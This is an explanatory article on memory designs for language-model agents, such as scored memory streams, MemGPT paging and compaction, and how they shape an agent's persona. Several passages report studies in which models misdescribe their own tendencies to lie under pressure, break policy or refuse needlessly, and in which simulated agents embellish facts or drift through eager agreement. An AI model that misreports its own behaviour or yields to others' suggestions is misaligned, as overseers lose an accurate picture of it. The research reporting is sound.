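# Memory architectures for language-model agents and what they do to an agent's character

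## What does an agent carry from one session to the next?

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search, edit files or send messages as well as answer. People now keep such agents running for weeks or months, give them names and personalities, and expect them to remember. The model itself retains nothing from one reply to the next. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, hold what it learned in training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. For each reply, the model takes in a stretch of text and produces more text. Its context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

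The harness does the rest. This is the software around the model that builds each prompt, runs the tools and saves the results. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless, which means every request has to include the whole conversation so far. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation instead, though a thread expires five minutes after its last request. The earlier replies in the history don't have to come from Claude, because a developer can write them.

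A session is one continuous run of an agent. Anything that survives the end of a session is kept in a store, which is any place outside the model that holds memory text, such as a database or a folder of files. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent called Ada, built on Claude Sonnet, that persists entirely through such storage. A structured document sets out Ada's identity, including eleven values and the ways each can go wrong. The harness inserts a fixed identity statement at every call to the model and adds relevant memories from past sessions. The model's weights don't change when Ada acquires a memory, and in principle a different model could run on the same documents.

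### One turn, from store to reply

Mara is an invented research assistant. Her makers wrote her a persona, which consists of her name, traits, values and manner, and it includes speaking up when evidence is weak. Her user Jonas told her on 3 March that he values bluntness. In June he moved from Lisbon to Oslo. Mara has also recorded that he is vegetarian, which is wrong.

In September Jonas opens a new session and asks whether a trial with forty patients is enough to support a claim in his grant proposal. The harness first builds the system prompt, the instructions that go before the conversation and that models are trained to give more weight. This prompt includes Mara's persona and the descriptions of her tools. The harness then searches the store for entries relevant to the question, adds what it finds, appends Jonas's message and sends the whole text to the model. The model may answer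 at once or request a literature search, in which case the harness runs the search, appends the result and calls the model again. When the model replies, the harness shows the reply to Jonas and saves the exchange. In many designs, a further call to a model picks out anything worth keeping as a separate entry. The contents of the context window are lost when the session closes.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the reading half of this cycle as a formula, given here without its time indices:

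a ∼ π(a | I, o, m), where m = Retrieve(M, o)

The model π chooses the action a based on the system instruction I, the current observation o, and m, the part of the memory store M retrieved for this step. Because π's weights and I are fixed, Mara in September can differ from Mara in March only through o and m. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, also describes how the store is updated. Its next state depends on its current state, the new input, the agent's action and the result. This creates a loop in which memory affects actions and actions affect memory, and Du points out that one bad write can affect many later steps. If Mara books a vegetarian restaurant for Jonas because of her mistaken entry, the saved booking will look like further evidence that he is vegetarian.

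### Embedding, retrieval and compaction

Retrieval means choosing items from a store and placing them in the context window. The commonest method relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a separate model computes for a piece of text, in such a way that texts close in meaning get similar lists. The harness computes one for each entry on saving it and one for the query at the moment of searching. It then ranks the entries by a measure of closeness, usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists treated as vectors:

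cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors for query q and entry d point the same way and near 0 when the two are barely related. The few highest-ranking entries go into the context.

Similarity search uses closeness in meaning as a proxy for usefulness, so it can miss entries the agent needs. Du's example is a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question. Similarly, "Jonas values bluntness" shares almost nothing with a question about a forty-patient trial, so the search could easily miss that entry, which should set the tone of Mara's answer. Keyword search helps with exact names, version numbers and error codes, according to *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes another approach, in which the agent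 holds only file paths and links and opens the documents when it needs them. This is slower but avoids relying on an outdated index.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and discarding redundant tool output. The agent then continues working from the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

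Summaries lose details. Du imagines an agent with fifty exchanges a day, whose history has been summarised at least three times after a week. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first round, but it is the kind of rare detail that disappears by the third. The example is hypothetical, though Du adds that it resembles failures people have reported in long-running chatbots and coding assistants. AAIF describes the reverse case, in which a mistaken conclusion outlasts the material behind it. Once the conversation that misled Mara has been reduced to the words "Jonas is vegetarian", nothing in her context contradicts them. Such a statement is a derived memory, a summary, conclusion or extracted fact made from an earlier record. Jonas could find out where it came from if it had provenance, a link back to that record. The record itself need not disappear.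 UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework Inspect, describes a form of compaction that changes only the model's input, while the agent keeps the full history.

### Four questions and five designs

It follows that text can sit safely in a store and have no effect on a reply. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, give this a precise form. They call a component of an agent's identity active at a given step if it is present in a way that can affect the next call to the model. Over a stretch of several steps, each component might be active at some step or other, or there might be a single step at which all of them are active together. With ◇ for "at some step in the stretch",

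◇(p ∧ q) ⇒ ◇p ∧ ◇q

and the converse fails. Mara's name might be in the context on one call, her rule about weak evidence on the next and Jonas's preference on a third. She would answer a question about each of them correctly, and still the call in which she judges the trial might contain only one. Perrier and Bennett describe the outcome as an agent that can "talk in character while acting out of character". Their result is a piece of logic, so it establishes that this can happen and leaves open how often it does.

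A comparison of memory designs therefore has to ask about more than storage. Four questions cover most of what matters for character:

1. What persists? It may be complete transcripts, extracted facts, summaries, the persona, or some mixture.
2. Who can write or change it? Du distinguishes fixed rules in the harness, a model that decides through tool calls, and a policy that the model acquires in training. People can have write access too. AAIF warns against mixing instructions that people have approved with notes the agent has inferred, because a guess can then gain the standing of a rule.
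3. What can a person read? Legible files are part of the answer, and a view of what reached the model is the other part. OpenClaw's *Context*, from the documentation of a harness for personal agents, describes a command that lists each inserted file and its size but does not print the full system prompt.
4. What goes into the context on every turn? OpenClaw's *System prompt* explains that the harness inserts persona files and a summary memory file each time and leaves daily notes for the agent to search. By default it cuts any file at 12,000 characters, so a file can be whole on disk while the model receives only part of it.

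Five designs differ on these questions. A memory stream, as in the 2023 simulation Generative Agents, logs experiences as dated sentences and scores them to decide which to bring back. It also stores reflections, which are general conclusions the agent writes from those experiences. Paged context, as in MemGPT and its successor Letta, keeps a small editable portion of memory in the context window and gives the model tools to move other text in and out. A vector store holds short texts, often facts extracted from conversation, and finds them by their embeddings. A knowledge graph holds people, places and things and the relations between them, such as Jonas living in Oslo, and can attach dates to each relation. Plain-file notes are text documents, such as persona files, that both the agent and a person can open and edit.

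Working systems mix these approaches. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) classify twelve memory methods in *Memory in the LLM Era*, and eleven of them retrieve at least partly by embedding. The five names are best taken as labels for what a system mainly relies on.

### Default character and assigned persona

An agent with an empty memory store still has a character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) trace that character to training. Training on text prediction leaves a model able to continue the lines of almost any character, and the later stages, called post-training, teach it to play a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues prompted three open models to play 275 roles and recorded their internal activations. The main direction of variation ran from roles such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultants and reviewers. Without an assigned role, the models were close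 to the consultants' end. Pushing their activations toward the opposite end made them more likely to identify as something other than an assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its position near the consultants' end.

This is the model's default character, meaning how it behaves from training alone, without a persona. Mara's persona is added to it, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. If she objects to the forty-patient trial, the persona may be responsible, or the underlying model may object to small trials anyway. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation that logs the edits agents make to their own identity profiles, has a similar problem. When an agent with a ruthless persona makes a kind remark, the remark may come from the model's training rather than from any development of the character. Only a comparison with the same model without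 a persona can separate these explanations.

An agent's character is consistent if its behaviour and its account of itself continue to fit its current persona across sessions, topics and users. If it has no persona, the standard is its default character. The standard refers to the current persona because personas can legitimately change. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, treat an agent's identity as a versioned contract that covers its core properties, lineage, mission, values and habits, and who may change them. An agent is faithful if it keeps to the latest valid version.

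### Three measures of consistency

An evaluator can check whether Mara recalls facts about herself, such as the rule in her persona about weak evidence, can ask her to describe herself, or can give her a weak trial and see whether she objects. The evidence is that tests of recall, self-description and behaviour often give different results, even though they seem to measure the same thing.

Zhao and Zhao gave sixteen synthetic identities to three configurations of GPT-5.6, which makes 48 cases. Each identity descended from an earlier one, its "direct parent". The agents named the parent in all 48 cases when asked for it directly, but in only one when asked for four natural sentences on who they were and where they came from. In a follow-up with eight of the identities, listing the wanted fields in the request raised the number of self-portraits that included name, parent and form of address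 from zero to seven. The agents had access to the facts throughout, but whether they stated them depended on how the question was worded. It is debatable whether leaving one's parent out of a short self-portrait is a fault, and Zhao and Zhao took only one answer per condition.

A more troubling problem is that models predict their own behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving way to pushback, breaking policy and lying under pressure. They then asked each model to predict how often it would behave in these ways. The predictions correlated with actual behaviour at +0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" produced predictions that correlated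 at least as well, at +0.28. Frontier models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

Other studies also find that models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour only weakly. In *AgentHabit* (2026), fourteen models picked descriptions of their own habits on everyday tasks, and their choices matched their most common observed behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Older studies of this kind are open to the objection that they used human personality tests, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing needlessly. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings of behaviour was still only 0.09, though it was 0.40 for wordiness.

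All three of these studies concern default character. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) examines assigned personas. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but barely changed their tendency to go along with a user's opinion (0.03), which should rise with agreeableness if models resemble people. The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation and the tasks were short, so the result is weak evidence about a current agent over months of work. But it is reason enough not to take Mara's word that she speaks up.

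### Drift, revision and loss

Drift is a change in an agent's stated identity or behaviour that nobody decided on. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in real coding sessions. They copied the context at various points and put an unrelated question to the copy, which left the session itself undisturbed. A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh chat might, after hours of coding, name Python as its favourite language. When they replayed one long session to 23 models, 17 moved at least 0.30 points further from the usual assistant manner, on a scale from 0 to 3, than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. The shift often appeared by the earliest point measured, and compaction did not reliably undo it. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the cause is long technical work in general rather than one agent's particular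 history.

From outside, a deliberate revision can look the same as an unwanted change. Suppose Jonas's laboratory rewrites Mara's persona so that she raises doubts with him privately before putting them in a shared document. Her behaviour should then change, and it would be a fault if it didn't. Zhao and Zhao test whether an agent adopts valid updates and resists untrusted requests. In their tests, however, valid updates arrive as system messages and untrusted requests as user messages, so an agent can pass by relying on the message type without checking who sent it.

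An agent can also lose its persona entirely. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, reports on Paul, an always-on agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, it began to refer to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could message its user on Discord, where the two were talking. The harness inserted the persona in the system prompt when a session started but omitted it when the session resumed. In a reconstruction with automated check-ins before the user's message, at least one failure of this kind occurred in 37 of 40 sessions without the persona text on resumed turns, and in none of the 20 sessions where the harness inserted it every time. Restoring the text brought Paul back in all ten trials. Until then, the agent fell back on the model's default identity, Claude, even though the earlier conversation was still in its context.

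## How does a memory stream decide what an agent recalls?

Paul lost his persona because the harness followed a fixed rule about when to insert it. In a memory stream, the harness makes most such choices with a formula, which it applies to the agent's records whenever the agent has to act. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design. Most retrieval-based memories still use its scoring, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026).

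Park and colleagues built a small simulated town called Smallville and ran twenty-five agents in it for two days of game time. All the agents used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each agent's memory stream was a list of records in plain English, each marked with when it was created and when the harness last retrieved it. The basic record is an observation, something the agent did or saw. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, might have observations that she is setting out the pastries, that a customer is studying chemistry and that the refrigerator is empty. The harness added everything within an agent's range of vision to its stream, important or not.

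Such a list soon outgrows a context window, and summarising all of it loses distinctive details. When Isabella was asked what she was passionate about, a summary of her whole stream led to an answer about event collaborations and a clean café, while a selection of relevant memories led to an answer about making people feel welcome and planning the Valentine's Day party. Context windows have grown a great deal since then, but Sheverev and colleagues still see reasons to select memories, since models tend to lose information in the middle of a long text and rereading a full history on every turn is slow and expensive.

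### Three ratings and a sum

The harness scores each record for recency, importance and relevance. Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the record:

recency = 0.995^h

The model rates each record's importance once, when the record enters the stream. The harness asks it to score the record's poignancy from 1 to 10, where brushing one's teeth is a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance is a 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Because the scale measures poignancy, it suits a town where agents have romances better than a research office, where a dry professional rule could easily get a low score.

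Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the record and the embedding of a query that describes the current situation.

The three numbers have different ranges, so the harness rescales each of them across the candidate records. The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a procedure called min-max scaling:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

The final score is a weighted sum of the scaled values:

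score = α₁ · recency′ + α₂ · importance′ + α₃ · relevance′

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so a record can score at most 3. The harness then adds records to the prompt, highest score first, until no more fit.

### A retrieval from Mara's memory

Suppose Mara runs on this design, and her rule about speaking up when evidence is weak is stored as one record among others. Jonas asks for her frank opinion of a draft that leans on a small pilot study. For simplicity, her stream holds three memories and the context has room for two. One memory is a request for bluntness that Jonas made in March. The harness retrieved it yesterday, so it counts as 24 hours old.

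| Memory | Hours since access | Importance | Relevance | Scaled recency | Scaled importance | Scaled relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona line: speak up when evidence is weak | 200 | 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Jonas remarked that he had renamed the draft | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Jonas asked for bluntness | 24 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.827 | 0.667 | 1 | 2.49 |

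The context includes the request for bluntness and the remark about the file name, but not the persona line. Mara may well be blunt about the draft's style and not mention the pilot study.

Retrieval also resets the clock. The two chosen records now count as fresh, while the persona line goes on ageing. If Jonas asks the same question a day later, the hours are 224, 24 and 24, and the scores are 1.00, 1.25 and 2.67. The half-life of an unused record's recency follows from setting 0.995^h equal to ½:

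h = ln 2 / (−ln 0.995) = 0.6931 / 0.005013 ≈ 138 hours

The persona line has a raw recency of 0.37 after 200 hours and would fall to 0.18 after 338 hours, a little under six days later.

Importance and relevance don't decay, so a record never drops out for good. Here the persona line would score higher than the remark if the line's relevance rose above 0.30, and a question that mentioned weak evidence could well raise it that far. But Mara needs the rule most when Jonas hasn't noticed that his evidence is weak, so his question won't mention it.

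Because of the scaling, the ranking of two records can also depend on an unrelated third. If the stream gains another trivial remark, unused for 1,000 hours, with importance 2 and relevance 0.20, the persona line is no longer the least recently used record. Its scaled recency rises from 0 to 0.36, and its score of 1.36 now exceeds the 1.25 of the remark about the file name. In Smallville, no record could be more than two days old, and raw recency is still 0.79 after 48 hours, but scaling gave the least recently used record a recency of 0.

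The weights matter just as much. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a test of memory methods in coding agents, adapts the formula with weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance. With those weights and the table's other values, Mara's three memories score 2.00, 1.25 and 4.75, and the persona line reaches the model. Whether the model sees her rule can therefore depend on settings that nobody chose with her character in mind.

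### Reflection

Scored retrieval returns single events, but some questions need a conclusion drawn from many of them. In an example from Park and colleagues, Klaus Mueller, a simulated student, has to name one person to spend an hour with. From observations alone, he picks Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he passes most often but hardly knows. When his memory stream also contains such conclusions, called reflections, he picks Maria, who shares his interest in research.

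The harness keeps a running total of the importance ratings of recent events, and reflection begins when the total exceeds 150, so higher-rated events trigger it sooner. Agents in Smallville reflected two or three times a day. The model first reads the agent's 100 latest records and proposes the three most salient questions that those records could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. Each question is then used as a query for ordinary retrieval, which can return older observations and earlier reflections. The model reads the numbered results and writes five insights, citing the records behind each. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, for which the model cited records 1, 2, 8 and 15.

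The harness stores each insight as a new record with pointers to the records it cites. Reflections can cite earlier reflections, so the records form a tree, with observations as leaves and more abstract statements about the agent higher up.

The pointers let a person trace "dedicated to his research" back to particular afternoons in the library, but they don't guarantee that the evidence is good. Mara might conclude that Jonas cares about animal welfare and cite both the mistaken entry that he is vegetarian and the restaurant booking it led to. When the scoring formula selects a reflection, it doesn't automatically include the cited records, so she may see only the conclusion.

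The stream also holds plans. Without them, the harness would ask the model only what Klaus should do next, and he would have lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. So the model outlines each day in five to eight blocks, then breaks the next few hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Plans, reflections and observations all go through the same scoring.

### How identity gets into the prompt

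Each agent in Smallville started as one paragraph written by a person. The paragraph for John Lin describes a pharmacist who loves to help people, lives with his wife and son, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The harness split the paragraph at the semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory. "John Lin loves his family very much" was therefore stored in the same list as later observations, such as the state of the refrigerator. Park and colleagues expected these seed memories to matter less over time, as new records accumulated and the agent's summary and behaviour changed.

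Identity also reaches the model through that summary, a short description of the agent that opens many prompts. The harness regenerates it at intervals and reuses it in between. Each time, it runs three retrievals, on the agent's core characteristics, its current daily occupation and its feeling about its recent progress in life. The model summarises the results, and the harness adds the three summaries to the agent's name, age and traits, which stay fixed. The rest of the description depends on which memories score well at the time. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) classes the description as a summary written to answer a query, along with the agent's summary of a neighbour it has just met.

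The released code seems to keep an agent's identity more constant than the paper's version does. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), includes a course built on that code. The textbook describes a short "scratch" file containing the agent's name, age, innate and learned traits, and lifestyle, which the harness inserts unchanged into every prompt. In the paper's version, Mara's rule about weak evidence reaches the model if her makers listed it among her fixed traits or if a retrieval happens to return it. With the scratch file, the rule reaches the model every time, provided her makers wrote it there.

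LangChain, a programming library for building agents, offers a re-implementation that also stores permanent traits apart from a self-summary, which it regenerates every hour. Some later designs add a separate graph for identity. Others give each agent more starting material. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (2024) built 1,052 agents and replaced each one's opening paragraph with a two-hour interview of a real person.

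A user could also influence an agent in Smallville by speaking as its "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat the words as an instruction. When a user told John in this way to run for mayor against Sam Moore, he decided to run and told his wife and son. Everything else was written to the stream automatically, with the harness recording observations and the model supplying ratings, reflections and plans. The stream is in ordinary English, so a person can read all of it, but they would need a separate log to see what the harness retrieved at a given moment.

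### What a hundred raters judged

Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing the agents at the end of the two days. They asked 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. Each of 100 raters watched a replay of one agent's life, could read everything in its memory stream, and saw one question from each group. For each question, the rater ranked five answers from most to least believable. Four came from versions of the architecture, and the fifth came from a crowdworker writing in the agent's voice.

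Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of multiplayer games. The full design scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflections and 25.64 without reflections or plans. The crowdworkers scored 22.95, and the version with no access to the memory stream came last with 21.21. Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the last two. If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, the full design would beat the version without reflections in about seven of ten comparisons, and the version without memory access in more than nine.

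Reflection clearly made the interviews more convincing, but its effect on character is less clear. All the versions drew on the lives that agents had led with the full design, and the reduced versions lost access to their memories only for the interview. Park and colleagues chose this to keep the comparison controlled, and they think it understates the differences. But no agent in the comparison lived for two days without reflecting. Raters also judged only written answers, a fifth of which concerned the agent's knowledge of itself, and an answer can be believable without being true to the persona or even to the facts.

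Agents also didn't always act on what they said. Isabella's plan to hold a party began as a single seed memory. By the end, twelve other agents had heard about it from her or from others, and five of them came. When Park and colleagues interviewed the seven who didn't, three mentioned other commitments. The other four said they were interested in going, but they had made no plan to go on the day.

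Recall was imperfect too. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard that Sam was running. Tom knew he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but he wasn't sure there was a party. The harness had retrieved one of Tom's two memories and missed the other, a small example of Perrier and Bennett's point that stored pieces need to be in the context together.

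Agents seldom invented things outright. Park and colleagues found that six of 453 answers about whether agents knew one another had no basis. But agents did embellish what they knew. Isabella, who knew about Sam's candidacy, added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail the model had picked up in training. Embellishments like these can spread, because an agent who hears one in conversation stores it as an observation.

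### Isabella's new interests

The clearest sign of a changing character in Smallville also involved Isabella. While she was organising her party, other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Neither fitted the interests she had been given, but she rarely said no. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues conclude that other agents' interests had shaped her own.

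They suspect the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and seemed to make all the agents polite and cooperative. If so, the model's default character led Isabella to accept the suggestions. Memory could then have made their effect last, since every conversation about a Shakespeare reading left records that were recent, related to the party and easy to retrieve. A self-summary built from those records would describe a woman who likes literature. This is drift in the sense used so far, because nobody decided that Isabella should change.

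It is still an anecdote. Park and colleagues don't report how Isabella answered the same question before the suggestions, and a model that agrees readily might have claimed to love literature on the first morning. Testing whether the suggestions made the difference would require asking a copy of Isabella without those memories. The model also dates from 2023, and its stiff manners and eagerness to agree may be poor evidence of how current models behave. But whichever model runs the agent, a polite yes can be stored as a memory and later shape how the agent describes itself.

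### What later systems kept and changed

Sheverev and colleagues see almost all later work as refining or replacing one part of the formula. Recency has been handled in the most varied ways. LangChain's *Time-Weighted Retriever* adds it to similarity, leaves out importance and measures time from the last access, so frequently used records stay "fresh". *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025), a simulation of travel in Toulouse, counts days from a memory's creation. A record's recency then no longer depends on when it was last used, but Mara's persona line, probably the first record in her stream, would always have the lowest recency. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) combines a slow decay from creation with a faster one from the last access, using weights found by trial and error.

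*AgentIR* (2026) combines keyword and embedding search and adds only a small bonus for recent memories, so that recency acts as "a tie-breaker rather than an override". This seems to suit a persona better, because a persona doesn't become less valid with age.

Even a sensible measure of recency can be implemented badly. *Measure Before You Manage* describes a harness that reset a record's access time whenever it automatically included the record in a prompt. The access times therefore tracked what the harness had displayed rather than what the agent had needed. Under that rule, a persona inserted on every turn would always appear recently used, even if it was irrelevant to the work.

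Other systems changed the scaling, the search or the trigger for reflection. *AURA* (2026) weights recency and relevance at 0.3 each and importance at 0.4. It divides the importance rating by ten instead of scaling it against the other candidates, so an unrelated record can no longer reverse the order of two others. Its agents reflect after every ten observations, regardless of how important those observations are. According to Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, that simulation library keeps the importance rating, the 0.995 decay and the min-max scaling but for now omits relevance, so the current question doesn't affect what an agent recalls. The library also stores at most 200 entries per agent instead of a complete record. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) compresses retrieved events into a running summary instead of adding them to the prompt directly, so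 they can lose detail through repeated summarising.

There is little evidence that the formula beats simpler rules outside simulations. *Measure Before You Manage* tested its adapted version on Claude Opus 4.8 against discarding the oldest material first. Over eight coding tasks, agents with the formula repeated an average of 0.375 fewer tool calls per task (95% interval from 1.25 fewer to 0.375 more), and rating importance took 285 additional model calls. Each run covered a single programming problem in at most twenty-five steps, so the results are little evidence of how well the formula would work for remembering a person over months.

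In a classroom experiment, Van Duijn and colleagues add a fourth term to the score for a memory's emotional charge and count negative memories one and a half times as heavily as positive ones. Two simulated baristas, Dolores and Maeve, have matching personality descriptions and the same moody manager, but only Dolores's memory uses the extra term. It can add 1.5 points to the score of a strongly negative memory, where the maximum score was previously 3. Van Duijn and colleagues write that such a change can measurably shift an agent's behaviour over time, as can changing one word of the personality description. They publish no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. If they are right, two agents with the same persona and similar experiences can come to behave differently because one recalls criticism more often.

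## How does an agent page memories in and out of its context?

A memory stream uses a formula to choose which records to retrieve. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets the model choose instead. Its design borrows from how an operating system manages a computer's memory.

### The operating-system analogy

A computer's main memory is fast but small, while its disk is large and slow. Virtual memory hides the difference from programs. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The operating system divides a program's data into pages, typically 4 kilobytes each, and keeps a table of where each page is. When the program needs a page that is on disk, a page fault occurs, and the operating system copies the page into main memory, updates the table and resumes the program.

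MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and external databases as the disk. But it has nothing like a page fault, which a program triggers automatically when it needs a missing page. A model gets no signal that its context lacks a useful memory, so it has to suspect that the memory exists and search for it. If Jonas's request for bluntness isn't in context when he asks about the forty-patient trial, his question gives Mara no reason to look for it.

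Virtual memory also protects programs from one another, because each has its own page table and can't reach another's data. The 2023 version of MemGPT had less protection inside the prompt, where the model could change its persona but not its system instructions.

### Three sections of prompt and two databases

MemGPT builds each prompt from three sections. The system instructions come first and explain the memory system and its functions. The working context comes next. It is a fixed-size block for the agent's persona and the most important facts about the user, and the model can change it only through function calls. The last section is a queue of recent messages, warnings from the harness, and function calls with their results. The queue begins with a running summary of older messages that have dropped out of it.

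Two databases hold information outside the model's context. The harness copies every incoming message and model output to recall storage, a searchable log. Archival storage holds texts of any length, including notes the model saves and documents a person uploads. In Packer and colleagues' experiments, the model searched archival storage by embedding similarity.

Mara's persona would go in the working context, so her rule about weak evidence would reach the model on every call, whatever Jonas asked. Unlike in a memory stream, a trivial remark could not outrank the rule. But if she had also saved the mistaken entry that Jonas is vegetarian there, it would be just as prominent.

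### How the model edits and searches

A function call is structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments. The harness checks the arguments, runs the function and adds the result to the queue. The result may be an error message, for instance if the working context is full.

Suppose Mara's working context lists Lisbon as Jonas's home, and he mentions that he has moved to Oslo. The model can call the function core_memory_replace with the old phrase and the new one. Oslo then replaces Lisbon in the prompt from the next model call on. The working context keeps no record of Lisbon, but the conversation about the move stays in recall storage. A second function, core_memory_append, adds a line without removing anything.

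Searching takes more than one call to the model. If Jonas asks in September what Mara thought of his sample size in the spring, the model first calls conversation_search. The harness returns the matches in pages, so a long list can't overflow the window, and puts them at the end of the queue. The model has to run again to read them, which it triggers by setting the request_heartbeat flag in its function call. Without the flag, it stays idle until the next event, such as a new message, a capacity warning or a timer. The retrieved messages take up room in the queue and eventually drop out like any others.

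Nothing forces the model to search, so the design depends on it continuing until it finds what it needs. Packer and colleagues tested this with 140 key-value pairs of random identifiers, where one pair's value could be another pair's key. Finding the final value took up to four further lookups. On their own, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored zero when three or more were needed. GPT-4 with MemGPT was unaffected by the extra lookups, but GPT-4 Turbo with MemGPT began to fail when two were needed because it didn't search enough, despite an instruction in capitals not to stop. On questions about Wikipedia articles, MemGPT often stopped reading search results before the end of the list. Current models use tools much better, but they still have to decide to search.

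### When the window fills up

The harness warns the model when the prompt reaches a set share of the context window, and removes messages when the prompt exceeds a higher limit. Packer and colleagues give 70% and 100% as examples, with half the window's worth of messages removed each time. For the original GPT-4, with its window of 8,192 tokens, this gives:

warning: 0.70 × 8,192 ≈ 5,734 tokens

flush: 1.00 × 8,192 = 8,192 tokens

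evicted: 0.50 × 8,192 = 4,096 tokens

Packer and colleagues estimate message counts roughly by assuming 1,000 tokens of fixed text and 50 tokens per message. The warning then comes when the queue holds about 95 messages and the flush at about 144, so the model has about 49 messages in which to save anything important. At the flush, the harness evicts the oldest 82 messages, keeps the newest 62, and has a new summary written from the old summary and the evicted messages. With the same percentages and a window of 128,000 tokens, the warning would come at 89,600 tokens and the harness would evict about 64,000.

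Suppose Jonas and Mara reach this point while working on his grant proposal. Near the start, he mentioned that the funder rejects claims based on fewer than a hundred patients.

| Text | Before the flush | After the flush |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's rule about weak evidence | Working context | In view |
| Jonas values bluntness | Working context, where Mara saved it in March | In view |
| Mara's notes on an older trial | Archival storage | Searchable only |
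| The funder's hundred-patient minimum | Queue, among the oldest 82 messages | Searchable in recall storage, and in view only if the summary mentions it |
| Jonas's latest question | Queue, among the newest 62 messages | In view |

If Mara saves nothing after the warning, the harness still has every message, but the funder's minimum no longer influences her next answer. When Jonas asks whether forty patients are enough, she may give a sensible general reply about small trials without realising that the funder would reject the claim outright. If she had copied the minimum into her working context, it would have been available when she answered.

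The summary is a weak safeguard against the repeated loss that Du describes. If a detail has an 80% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving three is

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

At 50 tokens per message, another flush follows after about 80 messages, or less than a day at the pace of Du's example. MemGPT improves on ordinary compaction by keeping the original wording searchable.

The Letta Leaderboard, a benchmark from Letta, the company that develops MemGPT's successor, includes a test of whether models save the right things. Letta had a simulated user tell agents a series of invented facts, then deleted the chat and asked about them, so the agents could answer only from what they had saved. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were among the best models across this and the benchmark's other memory tests. However, the conversations consisted of facts that the agent was meant to save, and a passing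 remark about how someone likes to receive criticism is harder to recognise as worth keeping.

### The deep memory retrieval test

Packer and colleagues' best-known result comes from a test of recall they called deep memory retrieval. They used conversations from Multi-Session Chat, a dataset in which people played assigned personas over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. For a sixth session, a model wrote a question that required knowledge of the earlier chats, such as where the two speakers had gone for lunch after surfing. Another model was told to judge the answers generously.

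GPT-4 Turbo answered 35.3% of the questions correctly on its own and 93.4% with MemGPT. GPT-4 rose from 32.1% to 92.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 38.7% to 66.9%.

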